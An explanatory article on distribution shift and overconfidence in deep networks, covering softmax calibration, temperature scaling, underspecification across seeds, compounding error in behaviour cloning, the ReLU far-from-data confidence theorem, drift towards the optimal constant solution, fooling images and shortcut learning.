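# Why deep networks give confident wrong outputs on inputs unlike their training data, and what distribution shift does to learned policies

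## Classifiers, policies and the data they are trained on

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the answers attached to a collection of examples. This procedure relies on later inputs coming from the same source as the examples, but in practice they often do not. The network can then give a wrong answer with near-total confidence. If it controls a robot, a car or a software agent, its mistakes can also lead to situations that the examples never covered.

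The training distribution is the source of the training examples. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use, and an out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would rarely or never produce. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave an early description of distribution shift as a safety problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listing it among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They wanted a model to perform well often on a new distribution, and they wanted some sign when it performs badly, because people don't know to intervene when a system fails silently.

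### From scores to confidence

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. With zₖ for the logit of class k, the probability of that class is

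pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits gives a photograph the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The answer is "cat", and the softmax confidence, which is the largest probability, is 0.84.

Doubling the logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the ranking the same but raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities substantially because the exponential grows so fast. Subtracting ten from each of the original logits, which gives −6, −8 and −9, leaves the confidence at 0.84 because only the gaps between the logits matter. A picture that scores badly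 for all three animals can therefore be classified as "cat" with the same confidence as a picture that scores well.

Whether 0.84 deserves to be believed is an empirical matter. A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with the share of its predictions that are right. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure of the discrepancy is the expected calibration error. One sorts the predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

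ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the m-th group and n is the number of predictions. If 60 of 100 predictions have confidence 0.95 and 51 of those 60 are right, the gap for that group is 0.10. If the other 40 have confidence 0.70 and 26 are right, their gap is 0.05, and the expected calibration error is 0.08. This error is an average over one batch of inputs, so a low value does not show that the model is well calibrated on a batch from another source.

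Temperature scaling can correct a network's confidence with little computation. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a held-out set of examples. A temperature of 2 lowers the confidence for the photograph above from 0.84 to 0.63. Accuracy doesn't change, because the classes stay in the same order. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, from 16.5% to 1.3%. But the held-out examples come from the training distribution, and a temperature chosen using them may be quite wrong for other inputs.

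A classifier's confidence can be badly wrong as a probability and still help separate strange inputs from familiar ones. The standard measure of this separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random out-of-distribution input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%, though the noise contained no digits. But when they used low confidence as the sign of strangeness, the AUROC was 0.90, because real digits mostly received even higher confidence.

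### A new breed and an aeroplane

Suppose a classifier with only two classes, cat and dog, is trained on photographs of certain breeds and then shown a dog of another breed. The input is new, but "dog" is still the right answer and is still one of the classes. This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, tested this case by training on 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds and reserving another 5 dog breeds and 3 cat breeds for testing.

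*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) considers a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs that is shown an aeroplane. Neither label is correct, and getting better at telling cats from dogs would not make either one correct. This is semantic shift, where the input belongs to none of the model's classes.

A classifier should label the new breed correctly, and one that raised an alarm at every unfamiliar dog would be a nuisance. The aeroplane has no correct label, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) conclude in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that the model should make no prediction. These aims can conflict. Engineers design image networks so that harmless changes, such as moving the dog to the other side of the frame, make little difference to the output. Li and colleagues observe that this makes the output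 poorly suited to detecting such changes.

### What the training loss does not reach

Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the correct answers. For classifiers, the loss is usually the average of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) over the training examples, where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the softmax probability the network gives to the correct class yᵢ for input xᵢ. Every term in the average comes from a training example, so the loss does not measure the network's output on inputs outside the training set, such as the aeroplane.

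Unlimited data from the same source would not help either. The average loss would become an integral over all possible inputs, with each input's loss weighted by its probability density under the training distribution. Where the density is zero, the network's outputs have no effect on the integral. Two networks could agree on every cat and dog that the source will ever produce, give opposite answers on aeroplanes, and have identical losses. Li and Hoiem describe what the classifier learns as "unregulated and unstable" wherever training supplied no inputs.

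The network still gives an answer for the aeroplane. It uses the same weights for every input, so adjusting them for a cat also changes the output for aeroplanes, and nobody checks that change. The output depends on the architecture (how the layers connect and what each unit computes), the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step), and accidents such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A classifier that learned to separate cats from dogs partly by pointed outlines might well treat a tail fin as evidence for "cat", and no training example would have corrected this.

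Even with a fixed architecture and optimiser, a training procedure can return many different networks that score equally well on the training distribution, and it has no other basis for choosing between them. This is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images they were nearly interchangeable, with a mean accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's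 accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

The same group retrained a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two copies trained with different seeds had nearly the same calibration on the four camera types in the training data, but visibly different calibration on a fifth. So the seed can affect both a network's accuracy and how far its confidence can be trusted.

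Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted one speech model six times to 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings, again changing only the seed. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook speech but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of recordings, where the run with the best audiobook score did worst. All the runs started from identical weights, so little besides the order of the examples and the random switching-off of units during training could explain the difference. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that changing the starting weights and data order left accuracy on familiar inputs unchanged but could make accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs differ by more than 90%.

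Behaviour off the training data is not entirely arbitrary, though. When D'Amour and colleagues brightened the images instead of pixelating them, the copies averaged 60.7% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Accuracy also varied little between copies on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, although any two copies disagreed on about half the images. Some of that disagreement follows from low accuracy, since there are many ways to be wrong. An architecture builds in assumptions about how answers carry over from one input to another, and many of those assumptions are good ones for photographs. A new breed of dog still has fur and a muzzle, so what the network extracted from other breeds has a fair chance of applying. There is no such reason to expect the carried-over answer for the aeroplane to mean anything.

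### Noisy answers and missing data

There are two reasons to be unsure about a picture. Suppose a photograph taken at dusk shows an animal so blurred that careful people split evenly between cat and dog. The right output is 0.5 for each, and more photographs of the same quality would not change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which means the answer is noisy given the input. Doubt about the unfamiliar breed is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of examples, and photographs of that breed would remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction to the distinction. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review comparing usage in physics and machine learning, ties epistemic uncertainty mainly to doubt about the weights, which more training data would reduce.

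Softmax probabilities must add up to one over the listed classes, so they express a choice between cat and dog, assuming the picture shows one or the other. Li and colleagues distinguish label uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the class, from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. Softmax has no separate output for either. The dusk photograph is familiar and should get 0.5, while the aeroplane is unlike the training data but may get 0.99. A detection score that uses low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar input can therefore flag the photograph wrongly and miss the aeroplane.

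Li and colleagues argue that even a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not identify the aeroplane as unfamiliar. With endless photographs of cats and dogs, they reason, uncertainty about the weights would shrink to nothing, but aeroplanes would be as unfamiliar as before. The argument seems to assume that enough data determines a single function. If many functions fit the training distribution equally well, as underspecification suggests, they could keep disagreeing about aeroplanes however many cats and dogs one collects. Even then, they would disagree only about which of the two labels to apply, and if they happened to agree, the uncertainty estimate would not flag the aeroplane.

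### When outputs affect later inputs

A policy is a rule, here a trained network, that maps what an agent observes to an action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop, in which the agent acts, receives a new observation from the environment, and uses it to choose the next action. The state is the situation of the agent and its surroundings at a given moment. Textbooks often assume for simplicity that the observation reveals the state completely. A policy is then a mapping from states to actions, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines it. The horizon is the number of steps before the task ends. A network that turns a camera image into a steering angle ten times a second has a horizon of 600 on a one-minute drive.

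The simplest way to train such a network is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on an expert's recorded actions. The camera images are the inputs, and the expert's steering angles are the correct answers. As before, the loss constrains the steering only on roads and in positions like those in the recordings.

A classifier's output on one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, but a driving policy's steering angle helps determine what the camera shows a moment later. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that this breaks the assumption behind most statistical learning that inputs arrive independently from one fixed distribution. Behaviour cloning lowers the loss on the states the expert visits, but the learned policy's performance in use depends on its loss on the states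 its own actions lead to.

A policy can cause distribution shift even when its environment stays the same. The road, weather and car may all match the recordings, but a slightly wrong steering angle still puts the car nearer the kerb than the expert ever drove. This is covariate shift. The right correction near the kerb hasn't changed, but the recordings contain few examples of it because the expert drove well. Another error then becomes more likely, a process known as compounding error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leads to observations absent from the demonstrations.

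An ordinary test on held-out recordings of the expert also covers only states the expert reached, so a low error shows that the policy imitates the expert well in those states. To learn how the policy performs in the states it reaches by itself, someone has to run it.

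## Why a ReLU network's confidence can rise towards certainty far from the data

The training loss does not constrain a classifier's output on inputs unlike the training examples, but the network's arithmetic still determines that output. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that in ReLU networks, a very common kind, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor brings the softmax confidence as close to 1 as one likes. The theorem does not determine which class gets this confidence, and nothing ensures that it is the right one.

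### Following a ray outwards

Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on unchanged if it is positive, or outputs zero if it is not. As long as the same units have positive sums, the whole network is therefore a single affine function, which is a matrix times the input plus a constant vector. Convolutions, skip connections and average or max pooling do not change this.

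The boundaries where units switch on or off divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions called polytopes, and the network computes a single affine function on each. The polytopes are convex, meaning that the line segment between any two points in a polytope stays inside it. Some of the outer polytopes extend to infinity.

Scaling an input x by a growing factor α moves it along a ray from the origin. The ray cannot leave a polytope and return to it later, because convexity would put the whole stretch in between inside that polytope too. It therefore crosses each polytope at most once. Since there are finitely many, it must eventually enter one and stay there. In this last polytope the logit of class k is

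fₖ(αx) = α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ

where vₖ is the k-th row of the matrix, aₖ is a constant, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of matching entries. Let m be the class for which ⟨vₖ, x⟩ is largest. Its lead over another class j is

gⱼ(α) = α⟨vₘ − vⱼ, x⟩ + aₘ − aⱼ

which grows linearly with α. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(fₘ) gives

pₘ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ(α))), summing over all j other than m

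Every term in the sum shrinks to zero as α grows, so pₘ tends to 1.

The theorem assumes that no polytope's matrix has two identical rows. If "cat" and "dog" had the same row in the last polytope, the gap between their logits would stay constant, so neither could approach certainty if they were the two leading classes. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway, and a violation would exempt only the inputs in that polytope. The output does become constant along a ray if every unit in some layer switches off, but this seems unlikely in a wide layer. The word "almost" in the theorem allows for directions in which two different rows tie for the highest rate of logit growth, and these have zero volume.

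The proof doesn't establish how soon a ray reaches its last polytope. For ReLU networks with two layers, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that predictions become nearly linear quickly once the input is outside the training range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain that the network has no training examples out there to make it form more boundaries. They add that extra depth doesn't help, because it makes the boundaries denser around the data and leaves the outermost regions unbounded.

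### Why temperature scaling cannot remove the effect

Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and that the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 0.5α − 1 in the last polytope. At α = 2 the gap is zero and the confidence is 50%. At α = 12 the gap is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%, and at α = 20 the gap is 9 and the confidence is 99.99%.

A temperature of 10 divides the gap by ten, which lowers the confidence at α = 20 to 71%. But at α = 182 the original gap is 90, so dividing it by ten leaves 9, and the confidence is again 99.99%. Any fixed temperature only moves the rise further from the data. To stop the rise, the temperature would have to grow with distance from the data, but temperature scaling uses the same number for every input. Having the classifier abstain below a confidence threshold also fails, because the confidence eventually passes any threshold below 1.

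Averaging the predictions of several networks can lower the limit that confidence approaches. Suppose five ReLU networks all become certain along the same ray, three of them of "cat" and two of "dog". The average probability of "cat" then approaches 0.6 as the input moves further out. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved under a similar condition that the common measures of uncertainty for such groups settle at fixed values. They found exceptions along decision boundaries, where networks can keep disagreeing. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proposes a Bayesian last layer, which averages over many plausible weights. This also gives a limit below 1, but *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that the limit need not be an even split between the classes.

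### Units that fade with distance

A radial basis function network can use the same softmax and training loss, but its confidence is low far from the data. Each of its units stores one training input xₗ and outputs exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²), which is 1 at xₗ and falls towards zero with distance, at a rate set by γ. The logits are weighted sums of these outputs, so they are all close to zero when x is far from every stored input, and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K.

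Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. If r is the distance to the nearest training input, every class probability is within ε of 1/K once

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, all ten probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 at any distance beyond about 2.64.

A ReLU unit measures how far an input lies on one side of a boundary, which can grow without limit, whereas a radial basis unit measures how close the input is to a known example. As an input moves away from the data, a ReLU network therefore gains apparent evidence for some class, while a radial basis network loses evidence for every class. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could fully solve the problem. Later designs make such a change. For example, *Provably Robust Detection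 of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) presents one whose confidence provably decreases away from the data.

### How far the noise had to go

Hein and colleagues tried the construction on four image classifiers. They generated images of random noise with pixel values between 0 and 1, then looked for the smallest factor that would raise the network's confidence to 99.9% when they multiplied each image by it. They also clipped the scaled images back to the valid pixel range and counted how many still received more than 95% confidence.

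| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Clipped images above 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The medians are taken across 10,000 trials. The digit classifier needed noise 1.5 times as bright as the original, while the house-number classifier needed a much larger factor. Even the networks that Hein and colleagues had trained to be unsure about noise eventually reached 99.9% confidence, though three of the four needed larger factors.

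Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, multiplied noise images by 10,000 and tested whether a classifier's confidence could distinguish them from familiar images. At a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images, ordinary classifiers for five datasets also accepted 99.4% to 100% of the scaled noise. Moving the noise images a distance of 10,000 in random directions gave nearly the same result, so the effect does not depend on moving straight out from the origin.

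Ulmer and Cinà proved that increasing just one number in the input is enough to push a ReLU classifier towards certainty, again under a mild condition on the matrix. They had medical uses in mind, where the input may be a table of a patient's measurements. Entering one measurement in the wrong unit, making it a thousand times too large, could have this effect. The theorem describes a limit, though, so a factor of a thousand may not be large enough for every network.

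### Images cannot go arbitrarily far

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to inputs whose values have an upper limit, such as images. Pixel values can be scaled up only until the brightest reaches 1, so a photograph that already contains pure white cannot move outwards along its ray at all. The theorem therefore does not predict what a cat-and-dog classifier will do with an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane.

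Confidence can still be high within the valid range, as it was for the clipped images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum. The theorem doesn't explain the confidence these images receive, because clipping moves them off the ray. Hein and colleagues also started from smoothed noise images, on which the four networks had average confidences between 0.46 and 0.83, and searched for changes of at most 0.3 per pixel that would raise the confidence. Each network's average then reached 1.000. A deliberate search can therefore find valid images that receive near-certain outputs, but this doesn't show that unfamiliar photographs usually receive them.

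In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu use "far" to mean unfamiliar sets of images with ordinary pixel values. When softmax confidence failed to flag such images, they found that overlap between the final-layer features of familiar and unfamiliar images contributed more than extrapolation did. They also argue that the usual two-dimensional plots, in which confidence rises steadily away from the data, misrepresent deep networks. The theorem is therefore more relevant to measurements with no natural upper limit than to photographs.

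### Normalisation layers

Many networks contain layers that rescale their internal values, and whether these stop the rise in confidence depends on what they calculate the scale from. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced layer normalisation to speed up training. This method takes a layer's values for one input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The values 1, 2 and 3 become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do 100, 200 and 300. Multiplying the input by a hundred therefore makes no difference to the normalised values, provided the layer adds its constants after this step.

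Batch normalisation instead uses a mean and standard deviation estimated from the training data. These stay fixed when the network is in use, so a huge input remains huge. Rashid and colleagues point out that confidence can tend to 1 only if the gap between logits grows without limit. Layer normalisation prevents that growth by keeping later values bounded, but batch normalisation does not.

Layer normalisation bounds the gap between logits, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1, but the bound can still be large enough to allow near-certainty. After layer normalisation across 768 units, the squares of the values add up to 768, so the vector of values has a length of about 27.7. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the gap between their logits can be as large as 27.7. In the two-class case, a gap of 9 already gives 99.99% confidence.

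Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for networks that predict numbers, in the theoretical limit of infinite width and averaged over the random starting weights. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit, but one such layer anywhere in the network keeps predictions bounded for every training set. They also constructed a network with layer normalisation in which other weights fit the training data equally well but allow arbitrarily large outputs, so the guarantee depends on how training selects the weights.

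Ziomek and colleagues also trained finite networks to predict a measure of structural difference on smaller proteins, then tested them on larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation explained about 50% of the variation among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for the network without it, although all of them did about equally well on smaller proteins. They caution that a bounded prediction can still be wrong, because the right answer sometimes does continue a linear trend.

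### Smooth activations and transformers

Many recent networks replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, which multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. GELU turns 3 into 2.996 and −3 into −0.004, whereas ReLU gives 3 and 0. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) notes that the two functions agree in the limit. But a GELU network has no exactly affine pieces, so the polytope proof does not cover it, and Ulmer and Cinà left the case open.

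*Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that along any ray a ReLU network approaches a linear function, while a network using tanh, a bounded S-shaped function, approaches a constant. The proof uses only how the activation behaves at very large positive and negative values, so the paper extends it to Swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, and it should also apply to GELU. If a classifier's logits grow this way, its confidence tends to 1. With tanh, the gaps between logits level off, and the confidence settles at a value that may be high or low.

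Rocha and colleagues checked this by training 15 small GELU networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. A single GELU unit is flat on one side, and 14 of the networks grew without limit in both directions because some of their units were flat on the left and others on the right. In the remaining network every unit was flat on the same side, so the output levelled off there. A comparable network with sigmoid units, which are bounded above and below, levelled off on both sides. They restrict their claim about divergence to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, noting that softmax probabilities cannot diverge. The logits fed into the softmax can still grow without limit, which drives a probability towards 1.

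Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, combine smooth activations with layer normalisation. Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers inherit the extrapolation limits of the small feed-forward networks inside each block. But if layer normalisation comes directly before the output layer, the logits stay bounded whatever the earlier layers do. A language model's input is also a sequence of items from a fixed vocabulary, and Ulmer and Cinà note that arguments that scale an input towards infinity can't be applied to such discrete inputs.

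Transformers can still be overconfident for other reasons. In *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023) attribute overconfidence in vision transformers to attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the input. They argue that standard attention barely preserves distances between inputs. An image very different from the training examples could then have internal features close to those of a familiar image, and the network could be similarly confident about both without any logit becoming extreme.

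## Why many unfamiliar inputs lower confidence and some do not

The theorem on rising confidence applies to inputs scaled far beyond the training data, and photographs cannot be scaled that far because pixel values are limited. Within those limits, many networks become less confident as inputs become less like the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the outputs often drift towards a constant that can be calculated from the training labels alone. Confident errors still happen, mostly when an unfamiliar input contains the features that separated the classes in training.

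### Drift towards a constant answer

The constant is the optimal constant solution, which is the single prediction with the lowest training loss if the network ignores its input. For a loss L and training labels y₁ to y_N, it is

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the constant output that gives the lowest training loss is the share of each class in the training data. If 60% of the photographs show cats and 40% show dogs, it is 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. For a network that predicts a number by minimising squared error, it is the average training label. For a network that predicts both a mean and a variance, it is the mean and variance of all the training labels. That variance is usually much larger than the one the network predicts for a familiar input.

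Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data. These included noisy and blurred images, sketches of objects the network had been trained on as photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, and new subclasses of known classes, as a new breed of dog would be. To measure how different each test set was, they trained a second, simple model to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. The score was 0.5 if the model could not separate the two and 1 if it separated them perfectly. They also measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the optimal constant solution. This distance tended to be smaller for test sets that differed more from the training data, and this held for all three loss functions they tried.

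The networks that predicted a variance gave larger variances on less familiar inputs. The simpler explanation that outputs of every kind shrink towards zero on such inputs cannot account for this. Shrinkage could explain a classifier's lower confidence, and if the classes were equally common, shrinking logits would also take the classifier to the optimal constant solution.

The evidence is weaker for text than for images. Only one dataset, a collection of Amazon reviews, contained text, and the small language model trained on it was the only transformer. To make the shift stronger, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less sure when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions towards the constant.

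The distances are also averages over whole test sets, so some images may still have received a confidence of 0.99. And a network can become more overconfident even as its confidence falls. If its accuracy fell from 90% to 40% while its average confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.70, the gap would grow from 5 points to 30.

### How unfamiliar features fade

Each layer multiplies the values it receives, called features, by a matrix of weights. The output is large when the features lie along directions that the weights amplify strongly, and small otherwise. Kang and colleagues observed that the features of training inputs often lie along the same few directions that the weights amplify. The features of an unfamiliar input lie only partly along these directions, so the layer's output is smaller, and the next layer shrinks it further.

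Suppose a network that classifies photographs as cats or dogs has five layers and would produce a gap of 6 between its two logits if no signal were lost. A familiar photograph that keeps 95% of its signal at each layer ends with a gap of 6 × 0.95⁵, or about 4.6, and a confidence of 0.99. An unfamiliar photograph that keeps 60% at each layer ends with a gap of about 0.47 and a confidence of 0.61.

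As the signal fades, the output depends more on the biases, constants that the layers add regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues calculated what their trained networks would output if the features at one of the last layers were all zero. This output closely matched the optimal constant solution.

Experiments on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images tested the earlier steps. As the rotation or noise increased, the signal in the later layers weakened, and a smaller share of the features lay in the weights' main directions. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends on sketches. Smaller networks showed them too, whether they used batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. However, the rise in confidence far from the data does depend on a network's normalisation.

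Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis covers a narrower case, two-class ReLU networks with no biases in the hidden layers, an exponential loss, infinitesimally small training steps, and inputs whose length is at most 1. Such training favours small weights, which in a deep and wide network leaves each weight matrix responding to almost only one direction. They proved that if the features at any layer have only a small component along that layer's direction, the final output is small too.

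Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar features miss the direction. Their experiments support this, but the theorem does not prove it. For networks with a bias in the last layer, they proved that the bias depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This bias matches the optimal constant solution if each class makes up the same share of those examples as of the whole training set.

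This analysis is compatible with the theorem on rising confidence because the analysis applies only to inputs of limited length. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so without the limit, enough scaling could make up for any amount of shrinkage.

### Strength and combination of features

Pearce and colleagues reached a similar explanation by studying the last layer. They describe a deep network as a filter that keeps only the features that distinguish its classes. An image without the expected features produces weak final-layer values, or combinations of values that were rare in training.

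Let z be the vector of final-layer features and θ the angle between z and the weight vector of the best-matching class. If the K classes have weight vectors of length 1 spread evenly in all directions, and z matches the other classes equally badly, the confidence is

1 / (1 + (K − 1) · exp(−‖z‖ · (cos θ + 1/(K − 1))))

The length ‖z‖ measures how strong the features are, and cos θ measures how well their combination matches the class. With ten classes, a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 give a confidence of 0.9996. Halving the length lowers the confidence to 0.95, and also reducing the cosine to 0.5 lowers it to 0.70. Weak features therefore lower confidence as a high temperature does, but the effect is strongest for inputs without the familiar features.

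To test the filtering idea, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels and gave it about 100 million random patterns, a tiny fraction of the 2⁸¹ possible. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but had digit-like features. The sampling did not favour digits, so the resemblance must have come from how the network responded to the patterns.

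On this account, a low score means that familiar features are absent, which can happen even when the image contains nothing new. For example, a sofa that hides most of a dog should lower the dog logit. A dog standing beside an unknown machine can still receive a high score, because all the dog's features are present.

### When the drift fails or misleads

Kang and colleagues found two exceptions to the drift. One was adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to cause errors. The researchers changed the pixels of handwritten digits in the directions that most increased the loss. By their measure, the altered digits were less like the training data than the originals were, yet the predictions moved further from the optimal constant solution. The features were also larger at every layer, perhaps because the attack had aligned them with the weights.

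The other exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away from it and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, though they are unsure. If they are right, the noise made the photographs less familiar overall while adding more of a feature the network relied on.

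Drift toward the optimal constant solution can itself cause a confident error. If 99% of the scans in a training set are healthy, that solution gives "healthy" a probability of 0.99. A network could then label a diseased scan from an unfamiliar machine "healthy" with near certainty because the scan's features had weakened.

A network trained with squared error has a different problem, because its output is a single number with no confidence attached. A model of house prices might return something close to the average price for any building it could not interpret. Rocha and colleagues argue that such a constant is in some respects more dangerous than an output that grows towards infinity, because people are less likely to question a plausible value. This seems right for prices, but when a ten-class classifier gives every class 0.1, it is fairly clear that something is wrong. The constant can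 even be useful, because with a suitable loss it can serve as a decision to abstain.

### Fooling images

The best-known early evidence of extreme overconfidence comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The paper used an evolutionary algorithm to search for images that people could not recognise but that networks would classify with near-certainty. The algorithm randomly changed images and kept, for each class, the image that had received the highest confidence so far. The main target was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

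The results depended on how the algorithm built its images. Images composed from regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88.11% across the classes after 5,000 generations. Altering pixels individually produced images like television static, with a median of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. A classifier of handwritten digits was much easier to fool. Within 50 generations, both methods could produce unrecognisable images that it classified with 99.99% confidence.

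The patterned images often contained recognisable features of the class the network assigned them. The "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies usually lowered the network's confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that a classifier has to learn features that separate starfish from the other classes, but doesn't have to learn what a whole photograph of a starfish looks like. An image can therefore lie deep inside the starfish region of the input space and still be far from every real starfish photograph.

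*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) reports that rejecting answers below a confidence threshold helped somewhat with unknown objects but did not solve the problem of fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet with 9,000 fooling images as an extra class. When they searched for new fooling images on the retrained network, its median confidence was 11.7%, down from 88.1%. The same remedy failed on digits, where the search was still finding new images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining.

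As with Hein and colleagues' altered noise images, finding such an image by deliberate search shows little about how often a camera would capture one by chance.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Misleading features can also come from the training data, without any search. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on systematically different data.

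Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features would have been enough to classify these images: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and position. The network learned to use position. When the researchers broke the link between position and class, its accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as random guessing. They note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented this particular shortcut.

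The network's confidence in these errors is not reported, but it is probably high. A moon at the top right has every feature that a network classifying by position uses to identify a star, so those features should pass through the layers at full strength.

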